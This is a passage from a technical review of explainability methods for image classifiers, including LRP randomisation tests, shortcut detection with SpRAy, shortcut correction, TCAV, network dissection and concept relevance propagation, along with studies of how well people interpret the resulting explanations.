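Hedström and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the randomisation test. One approach, according to Zheng and colleagues, uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. In the SSIM example, averaging ten heatmaps with independent noise would reduce the noise variance from 3 to 0.3 and raise the factor from 0.2 to 0.62, closer to the 0.8 without noise. Averaging makes it fairer to compare noisy methods with smooth ones, but it doesn't remove the similarities that come from the intact lower layers.

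Binder and colleagues suggested that randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, because it destroys the strong activations first. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the test in both directions on a method that hides parts of the input. In both directions, the method's heatmaps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was random.

Researchers still often treat a high similarity as a failure. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the top-down test to a classifier of apple leaf diseases. For SmoothGrad, the rank correlation with the original heatmap was 0.75 after the classifier layer was randomised, 0.81 after the next block, and between 0.20 and 0.32 in the remaining steps. The paper concluded that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its heatmap comes from the structure of the image. But these results would also be expected if the intact lower layers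 determined most of the pattern and SmoothGrad's averaging had removed the noise that usually hides it. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts, also compares the heatmaps of the trained and random networks with the input, which helps to show how much of their similarity comes from copying the input.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), two methods that divide the photograph into patches before scoring them kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86 after randomisation, although their rank correlation was low. The patches come from the photograph, so their outlines stay in place while the scores inside them change.

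For LRP, the newer evidence mostly supports the original criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested its own variant, SplitLRP, by randomising the last three layers of VGG-16. The resulting heatmaps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99 with the originals. Binder and colleagues' arguments can explain some similarity, but hardly a heatmap that barely changes when the layers that choose the class are randomised.

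Zheng and colleagues use their image-recovery theorem to explain why heatmaps from guided backpropagation, RectGrad and z-plus change so little when the weights are randomised. In their account, these methods discard negative terms during the backward pass, which brings the heatmap closer to the input image, and this happens even with random weights. Sixt and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, doesn't apply to guided backpropagation.

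How strongly heatmaps depend on the class also varies between networks. *CASE* (2025) used a statistical test to check whether heatmaps for different classes differ. On DenseNet-201, all the methods it tested passed, including after retraining with five different random seeds. Heatmaps from the last convolution differed more between classes than those from the normalisation layer after it. A result for VGG-16 may therefore not hold for another network, but anyone using LRP can check their own network by making a second heatmap for a competing class, which takes one more backward pass.

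## Finding classifier shortcuts with heatmaps

A heatmap may show that a classifier ignored the object, even if the heatmap looks the same for every class. Some classifiers score well by relying on a shortcut, which is something that happens to appear with the object in the photographs, such as a typical background. The best-known example of finding a shortcut with a heatmap comes from LRP's developers.

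### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network, and the other used Fisher vectors, a refinement of the bag-of-words approach. The Fisher vector method describes how small patches of a photograph differ from a set of typical patches, averages these descriptions over the whole image and over several parts of it, and passes the result to a linear classifier.

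The Fisher-vector classifier learned only from PASCAL VOC 2007, while the network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC 2012. On horses they did about equally well, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Average precision is 100% if a classifier ranks every photograph with a horse above every photograph without one. Over all 20 classes the network did much better, with 72.12% against 59.99%.

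Bach and colleagues adapted their LRP procedure for bag-of-words classifiers to Fisher vectors. For a photograph of a horse, LRP assigned the neural network's relevance to the horse, but assigned almost all of the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance to the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. Its heatmaps averaged over many horse photographs highlighted the same corner.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and traced the tags to one online collection of horse pictures. The tags were in both the training and test photographs, so relying on them improved the test score. Lapuschkin and colleagues named this behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

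They confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. In a picture they made of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier detected a horse only after they added the tag. These edits show that the tag changed the classification, but only in single images. Across the test set, the Fisher-vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with a tag than in those without one, but the network did not.

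The source tag can't account for the classifier's whole score on horses, since four out of five horse photographs don't have one. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied on the hurdles. For boats it relied on the water, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against "boat".

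Bach and colleagues measured this use of context by dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the box drawn around an object by the average inside it. The Fisher-vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network, and its highest were for boats and aeroplanes.

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses. They soon found a shortcut in the network as well, which shows that convolutional networks can also learn them.

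### Spectral relevance analysis

Someone had to look at the right heatmap to find the tag, and nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 values, and got similar results with sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
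3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and use these links to divide the heatmaps into clusters.
4. Inspect the clusters, starting with classes whose heatmaps fall into clearly separate groups.

The third step uses spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix. Let W be a table with a 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal matrix that gives the number of links each heatmap has. The matrix is then

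L = D − W

The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose there are four heatmaps, with A linked to B and C linked to D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between B and C changes them to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. Only one eigenvalue is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second still indicates two groups. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

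For the Fisher-vector classifier, "horse" stood out more than any other class. Its heatmaps formed four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles with other riding equipment. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tags, because a tag covers only a few pixels.

SpRAy also flagged the network's heatmaps for "aeroplane", where one small cluster had high relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needed square inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually added plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

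They then tested the explanation by changing the padding. Random noise lowered the score for "aeroplane" the most, while sky-blue padding lowered it much less. In photographs without aeroplanes, plain padding of a suitable colour raised the score, and it did so more at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes, so this was a smaller fault than the copyright tag.

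Lapuschkin and colleagues call SpRAy semi-automated, which is more accurate than their statement elsewhere that it summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The clustering can show that some heatmaps resemble each other and differ from the rest, but a person still has to recognise the tag, decide that a hurdle is not a good reason to detect a horse, and think of an edit to test the suspicion.

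### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

The horse case shows that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut, but not how often they miss one. Measuring that requires networks with known faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues tested several attribution methods on four kinds of fault: a background that gave away the label, wrong labels in the training data, weights reset after training, and inputs unlike the training data. The heatmaps could reveal the planted background, but they didn't conclusively distinguish wrongly labelled training examples from normal ones. The researchers also ran a study with 54 people on whether users can identify defective models from heatmaps, after earlier experiments on this question had discouraging results.

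Those tests assumed that the person reading the heatmap already knew which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues dropped this assumption and also tested explanations other than heatmaps. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know about the shortcut, especially when it was a blurred background. Some also suggested a shortcut in networks that did not use one.

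A blur is hard to identify in a heatmap because it has no outline of its own. Relevance on a blurred meadow could mean that the network used the blur, the grass or the colour green. A copyright tag is easier to identify because it is compact and lies away from the horse. Nobody had suspected the tag, so the horse case shows that heatmaps can reveal an unknown shortcut, though the conditions were favourable.

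*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score any type of explanation method on how well it detects shortcuts that are not known in advance, and concludes more optimistically that some methods may be effective. Such evaluations can compare networks with and without the shortcut, but someone checking a real classifier usually has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

### Finding and correcting shortcuts with little data

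Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether SpRAy and five correction methods work when data are scarce. They used five image collections, four of them in two versions. In those four, they limited the training and validation data to 1,000 images and made the shortcut almost perfectly reliable. In the "smiling" task, for example, every photograph had a watermark, which was bold in 98% of the smiling faces and faint in 98% of the others. The training data included only eight smiling faces with a faint watermark and eight other faces with a bold one.

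Ordinary validation didn't reveal the problem because the validation images contained the same shortcut. On a task about the brightness of a small square, the network reached 97.5% accuracy on those images but 51.1% on a balanced test set. Delzer and Bender therefore used average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each combination of class and shortcut. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50%.

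They compared these methods:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set with equally large groups.
- Group DRO retrains the network with more weight on the groups where it does worst.
- P-ClArC estimates which direction in a layer's activations corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
- RR-ClArC estimates the same direction and retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
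- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network changes its answer. A teacher picks out the altered images whose true class is still the same, and the network trains on them with the correct label.

All the methods except CFKD need information about which images contain the shortcut. The table gives average group accuracy in per cent when the methods had this information. For tasks with two versions, it shows the one with exceptions in both classes.

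| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Breast cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
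| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD was best in six of the nine comparisons, but its teacher was a second network trained on data without the shortcut. This network stood in for a human expert, and such help would be expensive in practice. Bender had also helped to develop CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because in most tasks it had only 32 images for retraining, and the network usually classified these correctly already. In the other version of the cancer task, DFR came first with 81.8%, while CFKD left the network's 75.4% unchanged.

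Delzer and Bender then ran SpRAy on heatmaps from a later variant of LRP to find out which images contained the shortcut. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The labels for background brightness were nearly perfect, but there were no usable ones for gender. In the smiling task, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with bold watermarks, and only six of them belonged there. Yet the watermark was easy to see in LRP heatmaps of individual photographs. More readable heatmaps didn't necessarily give better clusters.

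With poor labels, a correction could make the network worse. RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles when it used SpRAy's labels, lower than the uncorrected network. Results were unstable partly because of label errors and partly because most datasets had only two validation images for each exceptional group, too few to choose settings reliably.

Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and drew most clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubted that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reached the same result. Adebayo and colleagues had found explanations ineffective when the shortcut wasn't known in advance.

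However, some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have revealed shortcuts that nobody had planted. In one version of the cancer task, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so the network could have used it to recognise them. Delzer and Bender treated the bar as a distraction and did not test whether it affected the network's answers.

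### How pathologists might use these heatmaps

The colour cast in the cancer task is a realistic problem, because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies and grouped LRP with gradient methods. They consider these methods' close connection to the trained model a strength. The weakness, in their view, is that the heatmaps show correlation rather than causation and vary with the scanner, stain and hospital.

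That variation can come from the classifier rather than the heatmap method. If a classifier relies on the stain, a faithful heatmap should change when the stain does. But a stain colours the same cells that a pathologist would examine, so high relevance on those cells doesn't show whether the classifier used their shape or their colour.

In their review, Innani and colleagues don't think explanations are always strictly necessary. They cite a panel of 37 experts that rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based medical tests, but explainability only as recommended. When pathologists do use heatmaps, they can check whether altering the highlighted region changes the prediction, and separately whether the region makes sense to an expert. The copyright tag would pass the first check because the classifier relies on it to recognise horses, but fail the second because it has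 nothing to do with horses.

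## Why concept-based methods followed and what they add

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a class lies in one image, but not which property of that region the network used. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the network recognised the bird by the colour of the stripe, its shape or both. Comparing species didn't help much, because heatmaps for other birds nearly always highlighted the head or upper body too. Ras and colleagues warn that practitioners can interpret the same heatmap differently.

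A heatmap also covers only one image. To find out whether red matters for flickers in general, someone would have to judge many heatmaps one by one. Concept-based methods address these problems by explaining a network in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "red" or "striped".

### Testing a concept with example images

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user define a concept by collecting images of it. They called their method testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", it follows these steps:

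1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images. For some concepts, 30 images were enough.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations in one hidden layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights give a direction in the layer, from the random images towards the striped ones. This direction is the concept activation vector, v.
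4. For each zebra photograph x, compute how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(a)·v. Here a is the layer's activations for the photograph, and h is the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score.
5. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S(x).
6. Repeat everything with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

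For example, suppose the layer has two units and v is (1, 0). If the gradients for four zebra photographs are (2, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.02, −1), the values of S(x) are 2, 1, −1 and 0.02. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The t-test is necessary because even a meaningless set of images produces a vector. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras but failed the test, so Kim and colleagues discarded it. Of the concepts that passed, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and "female" for aprons, although the network had never received labels for these concepts.

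They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network often graded mild disease one level too high. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of the next grade up, and a doctor said she would like to tell the network to give it less weight. A user can act on a concept score like this more easily than on a bright patch in a heatmap.

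TCAV gives one number for a whole class and doesn't require a concept to match any single unit. But it doesn't show where the concept is in an image. It also shares the gradient's main limitation, because S(x) describes the effect of a small change. A positive value means slightly more "stripes" would raise the class score, not that the stripes already in the photograph produced it. The TCAV score also ignores the size of the effect, so the 0.02 in the example counts as much as the 2.

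### Captions that may or may not matter

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks where they could check whether the photograph or its caption mattered more. They collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. In one version of the data, the caption always named the right class, and in the others they replaced some captions with random words. They trained four networks, one for each level of noise in the captions, and tested them on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions should do badly.

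For cabs, the networks relied more on the photograph than on the caption, no matter how noisy the training captions were. For cucumbers, the relative reliance varied, and the networks did better without captions if the training captions had been noisier. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

Kim and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge the same thing from heatmaps. Each person saw heatmaps for one network, either the one with fully reliable captions or the one with entirely random ones. In each of six tasks, they looked at four photographs with their heatmaps and rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

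This is strong evidence that people can't reliably answer such a question by looking at these heatmaps. But Kim and colleagues used integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, so the result is only weak evidence about LRP or the deconvnet. Integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values, which can make sharp lettering stand out whether or not the network used it. The comparison with TCAV is also uneven. TCAV received "photograph" and "caption" as the two concepts and produced a score for each, and nobody tested whether the 50 people would have done better if they had seen those scores.

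### Scores that change from run to run

A new set of random images gives a slightly different concept vector. In the two-unit example, suppose a second run gives (0.999, 0.05) instead of (1, 0). The first three values of S(x) hardly change, but the fourth falls from 0.02 to −0.03, so the TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0.5. A score of 0.5 would normally mean that the concept has no consistent effect.

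Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of random images, N, grows. They confirmed the result on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same as N grew. They attribute this to borderline images, whose true sensitivity to the concept is zero. For these images, even a tiny error in the vector determines the sign of the measured sensitivity, so a more precise vector doesn't make the sign reliable.

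Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores, much as Kim and colleagues had done. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree. They would use all the images for a single vector and replace the count of positive values with a smooth score:

average over x of Φ(α·S(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero, so an image with a sensitivity near zero counts as about ½ instead of 0 or 1. With α = 1, the smooth score in the example is 0.62 for both vectors. As α grows, the smooth score approaches the original TCAV score.

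Schnoor and colleagues object to dividing the images because each vector then comes from fewer images and is noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Assuming normally distributed errors, they calculate that their score can have the same mean as the averaged one with about a third less variance. Their argument is convincing under that assumption, although the user has to choose α. They suggest setting α from the estimated error in each image's sensitivity, which turns each vote into a probability that the concept raises the class score.

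### Choosing the examples

Neither remedy helps if the example images represent something other than the intended concept. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures most similar to the vector showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the photographs. A test of whether "CEO" matters for a class could therefore partly measure whether suits matter.

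*Explaining Explainability* (2024) found this kind of entanglement between related concepts. It also found that vectors for the same concept in different layers can lead to conflicting conclusions, and that a vector can depend on where in the image the concept appears. For instance, if all the striped examples have their stripes in the middle, the vector may represent "stripes in the middle".

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found that different collections of labelled images led to very different explanations of the same model. The concepts were also often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. If a network recognises birds more easily than wings, it probably does not rely on wings to recognise birds.

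The classifier in step 3 introduces the problem that Kindermans and colleagues described for heatmaps. In their linear model, the best weights were (1, −1), although the object changed the input in the direction (1, 0). If the two inputs were hidden units and the object were the concept, an image with the gradient (1, 2) would have a sensitivity of −1 using the vector (1, −1) and 1 using (1, 0). The same concept could therefore count against the class or in its favour, depending on how the researcher computed the vector.

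One remedy is to subtract the average activation of the random images from the average for the concept images. In this example, that gives the direction (1, 0) if the lighting is the same on average in both sets. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this estimate because it is faster and at least as stable. They also found that different ways of computing a vector gave very similar results in their experiments, so reversals like the one above may be uncommon.

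The choice of examples also matters when researchers use concept vectors to correct a network, as with P-ClArC and RR-ClArC in Delzer and Bender's comparison.

### Matching feature maps to labelled concepts

Zeiler and Fergus named their network's features by looking at the strongest activations. Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced this judgement with a measurement in *Network Dissection* (2017). They combined several image collections into one called Broden, in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and textures. Most labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept.

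The method treats each feature map as an attempt to outline every one of these concepts. It finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the map's values exceed across the whole collection, enlarges the map to the size of the image, and marks the pixels above the threshold. It then compares the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry a concept's label:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The numerator counts the pixels in both sets, and the denominator counts those in at least one. If a map marks 100 pixels, a lamp covers 300, and 40 are in both, the IoU is 40/360, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a map a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU, computed over all the images, is above 0.04.

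That threshold is so low that a map marking 100 pixels could pass by sharing only 45 of them with a concept that covers 900. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked. They also had people check the labels for a network trained to recognise scenes. Each person saw 15 images with the strongest responses highlighted and decided whether a label described most of them. In the fifth layer, participants accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few words for simple patterns, and 82% of the human ones.

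Network dissection also provided a better test of Szegedy and colleagues' claim that a random mixture of units is as meaningful as a single unit. Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 feature maps of the fifth layer, replacing each map with a weighted mixture of all 256 without losing any information. For example, rotating a stripe map and a dot map by 45 degrees gives two maps that each respond to a combination of stripes and dots. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network classifies images just as well, but the number of different concepts that individual maps detected fell by 80%.

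Single feature maps are therefore special, at least with respect to Broden's concepts, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reached the same conclusion for a wider range of networks. Szegedy and colleagues' observation can still be correct, because the images that most strongly activate a random mixture may look alike to people in a way that no label in Broden describes.

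Network dissection uses a large labelled collection instead of nine photographs per feature, but it still considers only the strongest responses, so it can miss other things a map responds to. It can't find a concept that Broden doesn't include or one that is spread over several maps. It also measures only what a map responds to, so it can't show whether a map that reliably detects lamps affects any class score. That requires a method that starts from the score.

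### Relevance for one concept at a time

Achtibat and colleagues developed concept relevance propagation (CRP) for this purpose. It runs LRP from the class score as usual, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of certain channels, which are the individual feature maps of that layer. In the notation of the basic rule:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j)·δ_j·R_j

δ_j is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. The result is a heatmap of the relevance that passed through those channels. Adding up its values gives the channels' share of the class score, as far as the rules conserve relevance.

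The small network, f = 4·h1 − h2 + 2·h3, shows how this divides up a heatmap. For the input (2, 1), h3 is inactive, so all the relevance passes through h1 and h2. Treating each hidden unit as a channel gives these heatmaps:

| Rule at the output | Rule at the hidden units | Through h1 | Through h2 | Ordinary heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | (8, −4) | (−2, −1) | (6, −5) |
| LRP-0 | z-plus | (4, 0) | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) |
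| z-plus | z-plus | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

In each row, the separate heatmaps add up to the ordinary one. In the first row, which uses LRP-0 at the output, CRP shows that x1 received 8 from one unit and −2 from the other, while the ordinary heatmap shows only the total of 6.

A heatmap for one channel still doesn't show what the channel represents. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the channel with example images, as Zeiler and Fergus did, but they choose the images in which it was most relevant to a class instead of those that activated it most. Under LRP-0 in a ReLU network, a unit's relevance is its activation times the derivative of the class score with respect to that activation. If a unit has an activation of 10 and a derivative of 0.1 in one image, and an activation of 5 and a derivative of 2 in another, its relevance is 1 in the first and 10 in the second. CRP would choose the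 second image, whereas Zeiler and Fergus would have chosen the first for its higher activation.

Choosing example images by relevance instead of activation can change the interpretation of a channel. In a photograph of a safe, some VGG-16 channels were relevant to the class "safe" because of a watermark. In the images that activated these channels most, they seemed to respond to white strokes in general, but in the images where they were most relevant, the network was using them to detect written characters. Achtibat and colleagues tested the watermark's effect by switching off the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark region, and found that the watermark had helped the network but wasn't needed to recognise the safe. One of these channels also helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers, so removing the channel to eliminate the watermark's effect could make the network worse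 at recognising other classes.

CRP combines the two early methods by isolating a single feature, as the deconvnet does, and starting from the class score, as LRP does. It then shows other images in which that feature mattered. For the Northern Flicker, it identified channels for a red spot, black eyes and dots. The example images for the red spot were all red, which suggests that colour was important. The dots on the bird's body were the most relevant, although the ordinary heatmap had drawn attention to its head.

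### What CRP inherits from LRP

Achtibat and colleagues state that CRP has the same basic assumptions as LRP. In the table, the heatmap for h2 is empty with z-plus at both stages, so a user would conclude that h2 played no part. With LRP-0 at the output, the same unit is evidence against the class. The choice of rule therefore affects both which concepts appear in a CRP explanation and how their heatmaps look.

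The z-plus rule may also make the separate heatmaps less distinct. Sixt and colleagues found that relevance from different starting points in an upper layer converged to nearly the same pattern as it was propagated back to the pixels. If two channels respond to the same part of an image, their heatmaps could therefore look much alike, even if one channel represents colour and the other shape. Readers would then need the example images to tell the channels apart.

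CRP also works most simply when each channel represents one concept, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not generally true. They found four channels in VGG-16 that responded to buttons and seemed redundant. But for a laptop, relevance was positive for a channel that represented keyboard keys and negative for two that represented round buttons, and for a remote control it was nearly the reverse. Merging the channels into one "button" concept based on their activations alone would have hidden a distinction that the network uses. Users can select several channels together, but they have to decide which ones belong to the same concept.

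### Do people understand these explanations better?

Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP on people without special knowledge of AI. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants looked at explanations of how the models classified images with the border, and decided whether the border had affected the prediction. Each of the five explanation methods was tested on 25 people.

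| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw CRP explanations were significantly more accurate than those who saw any other method's. LRP led to lower accuracy than Grad-CAM. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but did little better than guessing. Participants rated the integrated gradients and LRP heatmaps as the clearest and the CRP explanations as the least clear.

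The result is good evidence that concept explanations help people check for a known fault. Participants still blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no effect. They also knew in advance which fault to look for. Achtibat and colleagues recommend also testing CRP on unknown faults, which earlier studies found much harder to detect.

The study also doesn't show which part of CRP helped, because participants saw the separate heatmaps and the example images together. *FaCT* (2025) used a better design for that question. Its survey, which 38 people completed, included 200 concepts from the paper's own model. Each concept had one version with heatmaps on the example images and one without, and no participant saw both.

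Other researchers have tested whether concept explanations stay the same when the image changes. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) found that explanations for noisy images were significantly shorter than those for the originals at every level of concept relevance. This difference doesn't prove that the explanations were wrong, because the noise may have changed what the network detected. But a user who sees only one version of the image can't tell how much of the explanation depends on details that noise can alter.

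### Finding and naming concepts automatically

TCAV and network dissection can only find concepts that someone has thought to include, so researchers have also developed methods that extract concepts from a network's activations. These methods don't require collected examples, but someone then has to work out what each concept means. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes the results of three such methods as coarse regions without names. Its own method gives each concept a name, such as "pointy ears", and a heatmap. The paper analyses 500 ImageNet classes and notes that some earlier work reported on as few as 10.

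Naming a concept makes it easier to discuss, but the name may be wrong. A channel labelled "pointy ears" might respond to any dark triangle, and on a cat the heatmap would look the same either way. *ConEx* (2026) measures part of this problem with a study of 58 people. Participants see a concept highlighted in a test image and choose the matching explanation from five candidates. They also describe each concept they recognise in one or two words, so that the study can measure how well their descriptions agree. Agreement would show that a concept is understandable, but people could agree on "pointy ears" and all be wrong about what the network detects. Checking that requires changing the ears in the image or switching off the channel.

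Even accurate concept names become less useful when there are too many. In studies with people, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations with more than 32 concepts were much less useful in practice, while existing methods used hundreds or even thousands. A method can keep only the most relevant concepts for each image, but then the explanation leaves out part of the score, and the user needs to know how much.
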